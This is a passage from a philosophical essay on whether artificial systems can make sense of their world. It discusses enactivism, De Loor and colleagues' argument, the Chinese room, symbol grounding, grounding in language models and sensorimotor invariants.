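# Sense-making in artificial systems: sensorimotor invariants, resistance and meaning

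## The argument that a machine could make sense of its world

In cognitive science, sense-making is an agent's treating the things it meets as good, bad or relevant by a standard of its own. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is a simple example. The term belongs to enaction, the theory that cognition is the history of a living agent's interaction with its surroundings, through which a meaningful world takes shape for it. Enactivists developed the idea of sense-making to explain organisms. De Loor, Manac'h and Tisseau, virtual reality researchers in Brest, France, argued in *Enaction-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2009) that an artificial system could reach a sense-making comparable to a human's, but that it would have to find for itself regularities in how its actions change its sensations, and work out with a human user how far each resists the other.

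The Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner, stops at the top of a staircase. Its manufacturer, iRobot (2015), explains how in a specification for programmers. The robot has four cliff sensors, spaced from its left side to its right. Each returns a signal strength between 0 and 4095, which the software also reduces to a single bit: 0 for no cliff, 1 for cliff. The robot updates these values every 15 milliseconds. In Safe mode, if a cliff bit turns to 1 while the robot is moving forward, all the motors stop and the robot accepts no more driving commands until the programmer changes the mode again. A one-byte command puts the robot into Full mode, which switches off the cliff protection, so the robot will drive over the top stair if the programmer tells it to.

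The cliff means something to the Roomba's owner, who would have to buy another robot if it fell, and to the engineers, who decided what should count as a cliff. It is hard to argue that the cliff means anything to the robot itself. The people who built and own the robot care about its survival, but the rest of the specification suggests that the robot does not avoid the edge to preserve itself. It reads its own battery charge, in milliamp-hours, yet in Safe and Full modes it never goes to sleep, and if left in either mode it will run the battery deep into discharge even while plugged into the charger.

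A person at the top of the same stairs, by contrast, can lean forward to see more of the steps or feel for the edge with a foot, and if she falls it will hurt. Enactivists have built theories of meaning both on her ability to explore the drop and on the fact that she has something to lose by falling.

### Enaction and its vocabulary

Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the word "enaction" in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, they opposed the view that the mind gathers information about a ready-made world and builds an inner model of it. They proposed instead that organisms bring forth a world of significance through their own activity, and that their past interactions shape that activity. Varela had already spoken of living systems that "make sense" in a 1981 talk, but *The Embodied Mind* never mentions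 sense-making.

The basic unit of this activity is the sensorimotor loop, the cycle in which an agent's movements change what it senses and what it senses changes its movements. In the Roomba, the wheels carry a sensor over the edge, the sensor's reading changes, and that change stops the wheels. Animals have far richer loops. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, give several examples. When the eyes move left, objects shift right in the visual field. When the head turns, the timing and intensity of a sound change at each ear, and the listener can locate the source from those changes. When a finger runs over a fine texture, the skin vibrates in a pattern that depends on the finger's speed. Each of these is a sensorimotor contingency, a lawful dependence of sensory change on movement. A sensorimotor invariant is a feature of the relation between movement and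 sensation that stays the same while the signals vary. For example, the way the vibrations change with the finger's speed stays the same for one cloth but differs for another.

A loop runs from moment to moment, while structural coupling is the lasting mutual adjustment of an agent and its surroundings that results from a long history of such loops. De Loor and colleagues repeat the usual example of a path that people make by trampling the ground, which then guides where they walk. In a biological example, plant roots release humic acids that alter the structure of the soil and help the plant absorb nutrients. The Roomba hardly qualifies, because it doesn't change the stairs and it stops its motors at the hundredth cliff just as it did at the first.

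Agents in the same physical place can live in different worlds because their bodies and histories differ. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll called the world as it exists for one organism its *Umwelt*; De Loor and colleagues use the term own-world. An organism's needs and capacities determine which physical facts matter to it. Sucrose is a chemical that becomes food only in relation to bacteria whose metabolism can use it. Gravity affects every middle-sized animal, while a microbe is affected mainly by Brownian motion, the random jostling it gets from the molecules around it.

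Enactivists disagree about where in all this the mind comes in, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three forms of the theory:

- **Autopoietic enactivism**, the original form, starts from autopoiesis, the process by which a living thing continually produces and maintains itself. Things matter to an organism, on this view, because it has to keep itself going.
- **Sensorimotor enactivism**, which Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë set out in 2001, starts from perception. To perceive is to use a practical grasp of sensorimotor contingencies: feeling that a sponge is soft consists in knowing that it will yield if one presses it.
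- **Radical enactivism**, which Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin developed, cuts the theory down. Basic cognition is a pattern of interaction that earlier interactions have shaped, with no knowledge standing in between and no representational content, meaning nothing that could be true or false. Content arrives only with shared social practices such as language.

Enactivists of each kind would judge machines differently. An autopoietic enactivist would ask whether the robot has any process of its own to sustain, and a sensorimotor enactivist whether it has mastered how its readings change as it moves. A radical enactivist would think it too generous to say that a cliff "means" something to a simple agent, even a living one. De Loor and colleagues take their account of life from the autopoietic tradition and most of their account of meaning from the sensorimotor one, and some of the problems with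 their argument come from combining the two.

### The argument step by step

The authors wanted to know how to build artificial systems along enactive lines. Programs that manipulate symbols had long had difficulty connecting those symbols to anything. Roboticists such as Rodney Brooks had responded by giving up inner models and relying on the sensorimotor loop, but the authors thought this still did not explain where a machine's purposes and meanings could come from. They reviewed simulated cells and evolved robot controllers and found that the agent's actions rarely changed its surroundings permanently. They proposed three remedies: an environment that the agent's actions alter irreversibly, guidance for the agent while it develops, and a human in the loop. The argument about sense-making belongs mostly to the third proposal, but its parts are scattered through the paper, so they are set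 out in order below.

1. An agent's world arises from the effects of its actions on its senses, so meaning rests on sensorimotor invariants.
2. An artificial system can set up sensorimotor invariants of its own.
3. Virtual reality lets its users construct meaning because it resists their actions.
4. A machine could negotiate its resistance with that of a user.
5. Such a machine's sense-making would be comparable to a human's.

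The claim that meaning rests on invariants has some experimental support from sensory substitution, in which a device turns the signals of one sense into signals for another. In the minimal experiments cited, a blind person can perceive something in space only by moving and finding what stays constant between her movements and the stimulation she receives. This is good evidence that this kind of perception requires invariants, but the argument depends on the stronger claim that having invariants is enough for a system to have meaning. The paper comes close to asserting this when it says that invariants evolving inside an artificial system are the machine's equivalent of "virtual sense-making", though the quotation marks, which are in the original, leave the strength of the claim uncertain.

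In their own summary of enaction, an organism's interactions settle into invariants under the pressure of viability, the need to stay within the conditions in which it can go on existing. But the sentence in which they call a machine's sense-making comparable to ours doesn't mention viability. The sensory substitution experiments cannot show whether invariants are enough without it, because every participant was a living person already under that pressure before using the device.

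There is little doubt that artificial systems can pick up sensorimotor regularities. De Loor and colleagues cite a simulation of foraging ants in which a neural network, trained by a reinforcement learning algorithm, formed internal structures that they take to reflect invariants learned from experience. Even in this simple case, learning took hundreds of simulated steps, which they regard as a serious drawback for a machine meant to learn during a live interaction. It is harder to say what would make such invariants the system's *own*. Rafiee and Sutton separate two questions that are easily confused, whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the criteria of success come from the agent. A controller that keeps a machine on a set course constantly measures how far it has strayed, but someone else chose the course. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and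 error from a numerical reward, can judge a whole stretch of behaviour by its results, but the reward function still comes from outside. Some researchers have built agents that reward themselves for learning to predict or control their surroundings. Rafiee and Sutton count this as progress but conclude that full autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized".

The premise about a machine's own invariants is true if "own" means that the system learned them from its own movements, which machines already do. It remains unproven if "own" means that the invariants matter by a standard that arises from the system itself, because nobody has yet built such a machine.

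The premise about virtual reality comes from Tisseau's earlier work, in which resistance to the user's actions is the essence of a virtual world. For example, if a virtual door swings easily when pushed at the handle but barely moves when pushed near the hinges, the user learns something about the door from its resistance. She would learn much less if it opened at any touch or never opened. This claim is plausible for human users, and it fits the sensory substitution results, since in both cases the person finds out what is there by acting on it.

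Negotiation is the least developed part of the argument. De Loor and colleagues do not define it, but they list what an interface between person and machine would need: an uninterrupted dynamic, no ready-made symbols, and processes that evolve on both sides. Five years later, *Connecting Interactive Arts and Virtual Reality with Enaction* (De Loor, Manac'h and colleagues, 2014) reported a small demonstration. A network of five fully connected artificial neurons, whose activity changed continuously in time, moved an entity through a three-dimensional space. The researchers had chosen the network's settings from randomly generated ones because its internal activity was rich. A user steered an avatar through the same space, and changes in the avatar's position disturbed the network. In a preliminary test, similar inputs at different times could produce entirely different activity, so the network's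 response depended on its history. In the trial with the user, the avatar's movements altered the entity's path, which the paper describes as a form of co-evolution.

The result is modest. The paper plots the two paths but does not measure how the user interpreted the entity. It also does not show that the network established an invariant. If anything, a system that responds differently to similar inputs makes invariants harder to find. When the paper discusses who might discover some regularity in the exchange, it means the user.

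The step to the conclusion has the same asymmetry. De Loor and colleagues use the word "similarly" to move by analogy from virtual reality to the machine, and they reverse the phrase: a machine that negotiated its resistance would create a "real virtuality". But in virtual reality the door resists and the user makes sense of it, not the other way round. A machine that resists a person in interesting ways therefore gives the *person* something to make sense of. For the machine to make sense of anything, it would have to be in the user's position and meet the person's resistance as resistance, which requires it to be trying to do something that the person gets in the way of. Negotiation helps because it makes the person an obstacle to the machine as well as the machine an obstacle to the person, but it does not by itself give the machine anything to try to do.

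### Comparable or incommensurable

The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with other passages in the paper. When De Loor and colleagues discuss sense-making directly, they imagine two artificial systems that evolve together with no human present. Each would have its invariants, and so a sort of virtual sense-making in a virtual own-world. They warn against reading human qualities into this, because the meaning such machines construct "cannot be compared" with ours. The machines would resemble the patterns that fractal algorithms generate, very complex and seemingly well organised, but incapable of forming social and shared meaning. Later, in a passage on interfaces, De Loor and colleagues write that a machine which negotiated its resistance and found its own invariants would confront us with a sense-making "comparable to that of humans". Then, in their concluding section, they call the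 world of a simulation incommensurable with the human one, on the grounds that physical nature is continuous and gives rise to metabolism while digital systems are discrete.

These passages are only partly reconciled by supposing that machines can produce something comparable to human meaning when coupled to people, but not on their own. This explains the passage about two artificial systems, but not the conclusion, which considers human-machine interaction and still calls the artificial world incommensurable with ours. The conclusion adds that such a world would be of interest only because a human might find some sense in the interactions that produced it.

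A better reconciliation distinguishes each participant's world from the activity they share. A person and a dog playing with a ball live in very different own-worlds, and the dog's is full of smells the person will never notice. They still manage a game in which both respond to feints and to refusals to let go. De Loor and colleagues may have had something like this in mind when they wrote of a "common sense" that person and machine might constitute together. If so, the shared activity is comparable for both, and their worlds can still differ as much as De Loor and colleagues say. The example makes the machine's case look stronger than it is, though, because the dog clearly wants the ball and a machine may not want anything.

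The paper is also cautious in its claims. It calls enaction a metaphor for artificial intelligence, and so speaks of "enaction-based" AI rather than "enactive" AI, the term other researchers had used. It declines to enter the philosophical debate about consciousness. It holds that a machine cannot have consciousness, an own-world or first-hand experience, and that it may even be "absurd" to speak of a machine having them. It is not consistent about this, since it later refers to the virtual own-world of its two artificial systems.

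The argument can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the machine itself comes to understand. It has its own invariants, makes sense of the user's resistance, and achieves something similar in kind to human understanding. Some of the paper's wording supports this, above all the phrase about the machine's "own" invariants and the proposal that meaning relevant to humans might also develop within the artificial system. On the second reading, meaning arises in the interaction and the human recognises it there, while the machine contributes without understanding anything. The talk of metaphor and the deliberate omission of consciousness fit this reading. So do the remark that, from the human's point of view, there is no intelligent system without a human in the loop, and the suggestion that machines should be tested on whether people feel their presence.

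The interactive reading fits more of the text, and the group's later work leans towards it without settling there. In 2014 De Loor and colleagues repeated their warning that machine meaning cannot be compared with human meaning, and their claim that human and agent create meaning together. They did not repeat the sentence about a sense-making comparable to that of humans. But the interactive reading does not show that the machine makes sense of anything. The same paper describes a reader so absorbed in a story that she shudders. There too, meaning arises from an interaction and a human recognises it, yet no one credits the book with sense-making. A defender can answer that the book stays the same whoever reads it, whereas the machine changes with its user and resists the user's actions. This difference may be enough to make the machine a partner in the exchange, but it concerns how the human's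 meaning comes about and gives no reason to say that the machine has any.

Both readings have current versions, now applied mostly to language models and learning agents. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) applies the interactive reading to generative AI. It holds that the model has no intentionality of its own but takes part in making meaning through responses shaped by its training data and users' prompts, and that any stance its output seems to express belongs to the interaction, not to an inner subject. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) also examines, from an enactive standpoint, whether people engage in sense-making together with language models. Those who want things to have meaning for the machine itself tend to ask what it would need to have at stake. Di Paolo (2010), in *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, proposed starting from autonomy, a network of processes that sustain one another,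 as the basis for norms by which a robot could regulate its own interactions. Froese and Taguchi (2019), in *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, doubted that deep neural networks or cognitive robotics had addressed the problem at all, on the grounds that things are meaningful to living beings because their existence is precarious.

It is not obvious why a human companion should help if the machine itself is to understand. De Loor and colleagues base their answer on the work of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Animals with greater cognitive capacities generally need more guidance early in life, and training restructures the learner's behaviour as a whole, so a machine might come to share our meanings as a child does, by growing up among people. This is reasonable for the content of those meanings. A parent who keeps a toddler back from the stairs does teach the child what an edge is.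 But the parent did not have to make the child able to fall and be hurt. However well a Roomba was taught, one command would still turn off its cliff protection.

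## Why handling symbols may not amount to understanding

When a Roomba reaches the top of a staircase, one bit in its memory changes from 0 to 1. The engineers could have used 0 for a cliff and 1 for solid floor, and the robot would have stopped in the same places as long as they changed the rest of the program to match. The bit is a symbol in the strict sense because its shape is arbitrary and the program responds only to that shape. Computationalism is the theory that thinking consists of operations on such symbols according to explicit rules. Gonçalves (2025), in *Enactivism and the Cognitivist Triad*, counts it among the three central doctrines of classical cognitive science, which flourished from the late 1950s to the mid-1980s. If the theory were true, a machine could understand without acting on anything, and De Loor and colleagues would have had little reason to turn to enaction.

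### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program would answer that he did not, although the story never says so. It could do this because the programmers had given it a representation of what usually happens in restaurants. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that such a program understood nothing.

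Searle imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. He hands back Chinese symbols by following the rules. Unknown to him, the people outside regard the three batches as background knowledge, a story and some questions, and the symbols he returns as answers. After a while, his answers are as good as a native speaker's.

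1. According to "strong AI", Searle's name for the view he opposed, running the right program is enough for understanding.
2. The man in the room runs the program, because he carries out every step that a computer would.
3. The man does not understand a word of Chinese.
4. Running the program is therefore not enough, and a computer that runs it does not understand Chinese on that account either.

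Searle thought that the brain is a machine whose causal powers produce understanding, and he allowed that some other machine might have equivalent powers. He denied only that a program could provide those powers by itself, whatever hardware it ran on.

Most critics accept that the man understands no Chinese but reject what Searle inferred from this. According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a larger system that includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand Chinese. Some defenders responded that he would then contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replied that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one has only the information that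 one squiggle follows another.

Searle objected that the systems reply assumes what it has to prove, but his own answer has a similar gap. A person's visual system works out distance from small differences between the images in the two eyes, usually without the person knowing. So a part of a person can sometimes do something that the whole person cannot do or report. Searle therefore needed a further reason to deny that the memorised rules understand Chinese, although the comparison does not show that they do, since judging distance is not understanding. The best reason he gave was that nothing in the room links the Chinese word for "hamburger" to the food.

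### Putting the room inside a robot

The robot reply tries to connect the symbols to the world. It imagines the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, which walks about, hammers nails and eats as well as exchanging symbols with people. Searle pointed out that this already gives up strong AI, because it adds a causal relation to the world that is not part of any program. He then put his Chinese room inside the robot. Some of the symbols that reach the man now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors in the robot's arms. The man knows none of this and, as far as he can tell, has just been given more symbols he doesn't understand.

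De Loor and colleagues in effect defend a version of the robot reply, so Searle's answer threatens their argument. If he is right, a camera gives a machine more input of the kind it already had. They have to show that acting changes this.

The man in the robot does act in a limited sense, since his symbols move its arms. But the rules dictate every symbol he hands out, so he never does anything to find out what will happen. If he could hand out symbols as he liked and watch what came back, he might notice that one symbol always undoes the change another just made, or that only some of the changes in the incoming symbols depend on what he does. He would be learning sensorimotor contingencies from his own trials rather than from the rules. A sensorimotor enactivist would see the beginnings of perception here. Searle could answer that the man has only found more patterns among squiggles and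 still doesn't know that one of them turns the robot's head. It is hard to settle the matter with this example because the man brings his own curiosity and a lifetime of experience to the task.

There are also two good reasons to doubt that the room tells us anything about robots. Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, argued in *Escaping from the Chinese Room* (1988) that the man now plays the part of the robot's brain. Nobody expects a brain to understand Chinese, only the person it belongs to, so we should ask whether the robot understands. The psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *Minds, Machines and Searle* (1989), attacked the premise that the man does everything the machine does. He can carry out any computation by hand, but he can't do what a camera does when light strikes it, because sensing is a physical process and working through a description of it isn't sensing. Harnad's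 point doesn't prove that any robot understands, but it means that Searle's argument, which depends on the man standing in for the entire machine, no longer proves that a robot doesn't.

### Symbols tied to perception

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) drew a narrower problem from the Chinese room, asking how the symbols in a system could mean something to the system itself and not only to the people who interpret them. His example was learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each string of characters is defined only by other strings, so looking them up never leads to what any of them is about. Harnad thought this would be difficult for someone who already had a language, though codebreakers manage something like it by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. He thought it was impossible for someone learning a first language, even with access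 to the whole of Chinese literature.

A common answer at the time was that a symbol system gets its meaning once someone connects it to the world in the right way. Harnad replied that finding the right way was practically the whole problem of explaining cognition. He proposed to build the connection from the bottom up.

Harnad began with the ability to tell things apart. A person who looks at two horses can judge whether they look the same and how much they differ. He suggested that she does this by forming and comparing iconic representations, which are internal copies that preserve the shapes the horses cast on her retinas. She can't use these copies to recognise something as a horse, because there are too many of them and they blend into copies of mules and donkeys. To recognise a horse, she needs a categorical representation, which keeps only the features that reliably separate horses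 from things she might confuse with them. A neural network could learn these features from examples if it received the correct name with each example. The word "horse" then attaches to the categorical representation of horses, and "stripes" attaches to its own representation in the same way.

Only at this point do symbols combine. Harnad's example is:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who had never seen a zebra, but could recognise horses and stripes, could use this formula to identify one on first sight. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes", and he thought that the rest of the language could be built in the same way. Only a small number of words may need direct grounding, and definitions can supply the rest. *Vector Grounding?* (Harnad, 2023) puts the number at about 1,000, based on a dictionary study Harnad took part in.

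On Harnad's account, symbols have meaning for a system when they combine systematically and the system can discriminate, identify and describe the things they refer to. He granted that even this would not guarantee subjective meaning. He did not claim that a retinal copy of a horse means a horse, any more than a camera's image does. His proposal is also less enactive than it may look, because its invariants are features of the image that stay the same from one horse to the next, whereas a sensorimotor invariant is a property of the relation between movement and sensation. He discussed motor skills only in a footnote, where he assumed that his account of the senses would also apply to them.

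A weak point is the feedback that tells the network the right name. If a person supplies it, the network relies largely on that person's understanding of what a horse is. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi turned this problem into a general test in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005). Under their "zero semantical commitment condition", a solution may not install meanings in the agent beforehand or rely on someone who already has them to upload them later. The agent may have any non-semantic abilities, such as perceiving, computing and learning by trial and error. They examined eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's, and concluded that all of them broke the condition.

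The test may be too demanding. Parents tell children the names of things, and we don't usually consider the children's words meaningless as a result. The best defence of the condition is that a child told the word "cat" has usually already chased the cat and been scratched by it, so the parent is adding a name to a distinction the child already makes. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, describes early word learning in these terms. If this is right, the condition is best read as forbidding the designer to supply the distinctions, though it may permit help with the labels.

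The roboticist Luc Steels believed that his machines met the standard. In his 2008 paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem Has Been Solved. So What's Next?*, he based this claim on games between robots. Two robots look at the same scene, such as a set of coloured samples. One picks a sample, finds a colour category that sets it apart from the others, and says a word for that category. The other points to the sample it takes the word to refer to. If it points to the right one, both robots strengthen the link between the word and the category they used. Otherwise, the speaker indicates the intended sample and both adjust. The robots start without words or colour categories and make new ones whenever those they have fail. After many games in changing pairs, the population shares a vocabulary that no programmer wrote.

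This is an advance on a network trained with labels, because the robots' own exchanges produce the distinctions as well as the words. Whether it satisfies Taddeo and Floridi depends on whether the rules of the game count as meaning supplied from outside. Steels decided that pointing to the intended sample would be a success and that a robot should change its categories after a failure. The robots have no use for colours outside the game. His experiments show how symbols can come to refer to things without a designer defining them. They don't explain why referring to those things should matter to a robot, which is the question autopoietic enactivists care about most.

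### Which facts matter

A horse in a striped blanket satisfies Harnad's formula for a zebra. Requiring the stripes to be on the animal's coat would rule out the blanket, but not a painted horse. A person at a stable would see at once that the animal in the blanket was a horse, without working through a list of exceptions.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who drew on Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty, had made this the centre of his case against AI in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In one of his examples, a program for betting on horse races might do well with the horse's age, its past performance and the jockey's name. But sometimes the horse's allergy to goldenrod, or a quarrel the jockey has just had with the owner, decides the race. Any fact could be relevant, so the program needs a rule for deciding which ones are. That rule applies only in some situations, so the program needs another rule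 to recognise those situations, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought that people escape this regress because they have bodies and needs and are already doing something. The facts relevant to that activity stand out, so people never start from a neutral list.

Harnad had seen the same kind of failure in programs that described a scene sensibly but lacked the information that a telephone does not vanish when the caller hangs up. He attributed this to ungrounded symbols. The programmer keeps adding facts to make up for the missing connection between the symbols and the world. Dreyfus's diagnosis goes further, since a robot could have a perfectly grounded symbol for goldenrod and still have no reason to think of it at the races. Rafiee and Sutton restate his view for present-day AI. Everything resembles everything else in countless ways, and which resemblances matter depends on an agent's goals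 and needs.

The objection is now much weaker as a prediction about what machines without bodies can do. Hand-written rules did fail in the way Dreyfus described, and researchers largely gave them up. But language models, which learn statistical patterns from text, deal easily with hung-up telephones and horses in blankets without anyone having written a rule for either. They learned what tends to be relevant from the writing of people to whom it was relevant. An enactivist can still say that the standard of relevance is borrowed, but that claim is about where the standard comes from and no longer implies that the machine will make foolish mistakes.

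### Meaning without a body

Philosophers can agree with Searle, Harnad and Dreyfus that a program alone is not enough for meaning, yet see no special role for the body. Those who take this view have developed three main accounts of what else meaning could consist in.

One is inferential role, the view that a word gets its meaning from the conclusions people draw with it. This works very well for "and". Someone who infers both "it is raining" and "it is cold" from "it is raining and it is cold", and who infers the combined sentence from the two separate ones, fully understands the word, and sensory input would add nothing. The view is also plausible for "larger" and "bachelor". If it held for all words, the Chinese dictionary would not lead endlessly from one meaningless symbol to another, because the pattern of connections between the symbols would itself be their meaning.

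In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out that a pattern fits too many things. If a system has *n* symbols and a relation *R* that holds between some pairs of them, we can take any *n* objects and assign a different object *f*(*s*) to each symbol *s*. We can then define a relation *R′* that holds between *f*(*s*) and *f*(*t*) exactly when *R* holds between *s* and *t*. The objects now have the same pattern as the symbols, whether they are horses or teaspoons. To rule out unintended matches, one has to say which relations among objects count and what ties this system to them, and the internal pattern cannot determine that.

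A second account explains meaning by causal history. Most people have never encountered enriched uranium, yet they can talk about it and make false statements about it. They learned the word from others, who learned it from others still, in a chain that leads back to physicists who handled the material. This is a strong point against the view that each speaker needs personal contact with whatever she means. But causal links are too common to explain meaning on their own. Smoke carries information about fire, but it means nothing to the chimney and, unlike a thought, cannot be mistaken.

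The third account, teleosemantics, explains mistakes by adding a function. Certain neurons in the visual cortex fire when there is an edge in view. Evolution favoured them because they did this, so their function is to detect edges, and firing when there is no edge is a mistake. Learning can confer a function in a similar way. Unlike the other two accounts, teleosemantics derives the difference between correct and incorrect from a history in which nothing yet had meaning. Philosophers usually illustrate its own difficulty with a frog, which snaps at flies but also at small pellets. The frog's evolutionary history fits equally well with a detector for flies and a detector for small dark moving things, so it doesn't settle whether snapping at a pellet is a mistake.

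### Language models as a test case

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, used the causal and functional accounts to argue that language models can have states that are about the world. These models handle vectors, which are lists of numbers, instead of discrete symbols, but the old worry about ungrounded symbols applies to them too. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still holds that text is as ungrounded as any other symbols. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the point in 2020 with an imaginary octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistics of their messages and begins to answer in their place. The octopus has never seen a coconut, so its replies about coconuts seem to have meaning only for the castaways.

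Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things researchers mean by "grounding". A representation may be connected to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to a conversation partner's understanding or to a database. It may also be connected to the thing it is about, which they call referential grounding. They argue that only referential grounding answers the original problem, because the other kinds connect one representation to another. They make the same criticism of Harnad's own solution, since linking the word "horse" to a stored image does not explain how the image comes to be about horses.

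When experimenters gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, a few colour names with their numerical codes, it was good at supplying the codes for other colours. Another group found that 12 models trained only on text and 14 trained only on images arrange their representations so similarly that a simple linear mapping connects them. The philosopher Anders Søgaard has suggested that such a match between a model's vector space and the world could solve the grounding problem, a proposal that *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) takes up. The colour match is a real discovery because the experimenters fixed the relations among colours in advance, whereas Newman's construction invents relations to fit. Coelho Mollo and Millière nonetheless hold that a mapping is not enough for reference unless the right causes and history accompany it.

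The abstract of the published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), states the two conditions: a system's internal states must stand in suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information. Language models meet the causal condition indirectly, through the people who wrote the text, much as most of us are connected to uranium only through other people. The paper's case for the functional condition rests mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank a model's answers for qualities such as truthfulness, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model is adjusted to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This training preserves internal states that help the model give true answers, so conveying how things are becomes part of their function.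 The paper suggests, more tentatively, that training on prediction alone may sometimes give internal states such a function. Othello-GPT, a network trained only on written records of the board game Othello, formed an internal record of the position on the board, apparently because this helped it predict legal moves.

On this account, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. SayCan, a system from 2022, used a language model to break a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, but the robot's success or failure never altered the model, which was in much the same position as Searle's man inside the robot. By contrast, Felix Hill and colleagues trained an agent in 2020 that moved around a virtual room, learned that an unfamiliar object was "a dax", and earned a reward for picking up the dax when told to. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that its words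 were grounded, at least in the virtual world. They noted on the Brains Blog in 2026 that recent robot models learn from images, language and records of movement together, so that some of their internal states persist because they lead to successful actions.

These cases suggest a better answer to Searle than the original robot reply. Giving a program limbs changes nothing if its rules stay the same. But when a system keeps or discards internal states according to the results of its actions, those states acquire a function that involves the world. The man in Searle's room, who follows fixed rules, has nothing comparable.

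Harnad was not persuaded, though he admitted that he had only skimmed the paper. He replied that words can ground other words, but some words must be grounded directly. Blind people learn about colour from the sighted by connecting what they hear to their own direct experience of other things, and a language model has no such experience. He thought a robot that could recognise and handle what its basic words refer to might be able to ground them. This is a reasonable account of how people understand descriptions, but it only partly addresses Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument. They were asking whether a model's states are about anything, and they state that a positive answer would not show that the model understands.

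Cojocariu attacks the functional condition more directly. Frogs whose detectors missed too many flies went hungry, so selection depended directly on the flies. Human raters do the selecting for a language model, so its connection to the world depends on theirs. The objection has some force, since an answer that raters wrongly believe to be true earns the same reward as a true one. It is weaker where no rater judges the output, as when developers reward a model for writing code that passes tests. Even raters can check facts, so their ratings should favour truth to some extent.

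Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul proposed that language models have "instrumental knowledge", which consists in being able to carry out tasks, and that in acquiring it the models might pick up some of the causal structure of the real world. In *LLMs Don't Know Anything* (2024), Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson gave the enactive reply that this proposal treats a model as an agent and derives causal understanding from mere prediction. Their example, as Rafiee and Sutton report it, is a system that has learned the sequence of a traffic light. It can predict that red will follow yellow, but when the light breaks down it does not know how to stop the traffic or find the fault.

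Predicting what follows what is different from working out what would happen if one intervened, and observation alone is often not enough to distinguish a cause from a coincidence. But text is full of reports by people who did intervene. A language model can explain how to deal with a broken traffic light because electricians and police officers have written about it. The objection that the model is not an agent is therefore more convincing than the objection that it lacks causal information, though even the objection about agency is weaker for a system that runs code, sees the error and tries again.

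These arguments establish that formal structure alone does not determine meaning. Searle's room illustrates this, and Newman's construction proves a version of it. Even Coelho Mollo and Millière, who are sympathetic to language models, look for meaning in causes and history outside the vectors. But the arguments do not show that a system must act to have meaning, so De Loor and colleagues need a separate reason to think that sensorimotor invariants supply something that testimony and training cannot.

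In a thought experiment from Coelho Mollo and Millière, millions of people wear implants from birth that record everything they sense and every movement they make. A network learns to predict the recordings so well that its continuations look just like real ones. It would contain as much information about how sensation depends on movement as any person has, yet it would never have moved. If it lacks something that each of those people had, it must be something an agent gains by making the movements itself.

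## Sensorimotor invariants: what stays the same as an agent moves

The recordings from those implants would contain both what each person sensed and how she moved. Sensorimotor contingencies connect the two. O'Regan and Noë (2001) defined them as "the rules governing the sensory changes produced by various motor actions" (quoted in Mossio and Taraborelli, 2008, *Action-Dependent Perceptual Invariants*). Someone looking at a ticking clock can enlarge its image by walking towards it and lose the image by closing her eyes. Closing her eyes doesn't change the sound of the ticking, but turning her head makes it louder in one ear and softer in the other. O'Regan and Noë thought that these kinds of differences distinguish seeing from hearing.

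A contingency may hold only in particular surroundings, but the invariants that matter most for the argument about machines also hold when the surroundings change. *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* (Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that slides two light sensors along a straight line among five lamps. As it moves, the two readings trace a curve. If someone rearranges the lamps, the same movements trace a completely different curve, so the readings alone are a poor guide to where the sensors are.

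The researchers then give the agent two motors that push the sensors along the same line. Suppose the two pushes add up. The commands (1, 4), (2, 3) and (5, 0) all bring the sensors to position 5, so all three produce the same readings. Rearranging the lamps changes the readings, but they are still identical for all three commands. The researchers call such a set of commands a "point of view", because an outside observer would describe it as one place from which the agent looks at the world.

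### Invariants in the stimulus

The psychologist James Gibson had built a theory of perception on invariants long before O'Regan and Noë, but he looked for them in the stimulation itself. A standard example from his tradition is the cross ratio. For four points *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* in order along a straight line, it is

(*AD* × *BC*) / (*AC* × *BD*)

Four nails at equal intervals along a plank have a cross ratio of (3 × 1) / (2 × 2) = 0.75. In a photograph taken from one end, the gaps between the nails shrink with distance, say to 75, 45 and 30 pixels. The cross ratio in the photograph is (150 × 45) / (120 × 75), which is also 0.75. It keeps this value from other viewpoints as long as the nails stay where they are on the plank, so a constant cross ratio is evidence that the plank is rigid.

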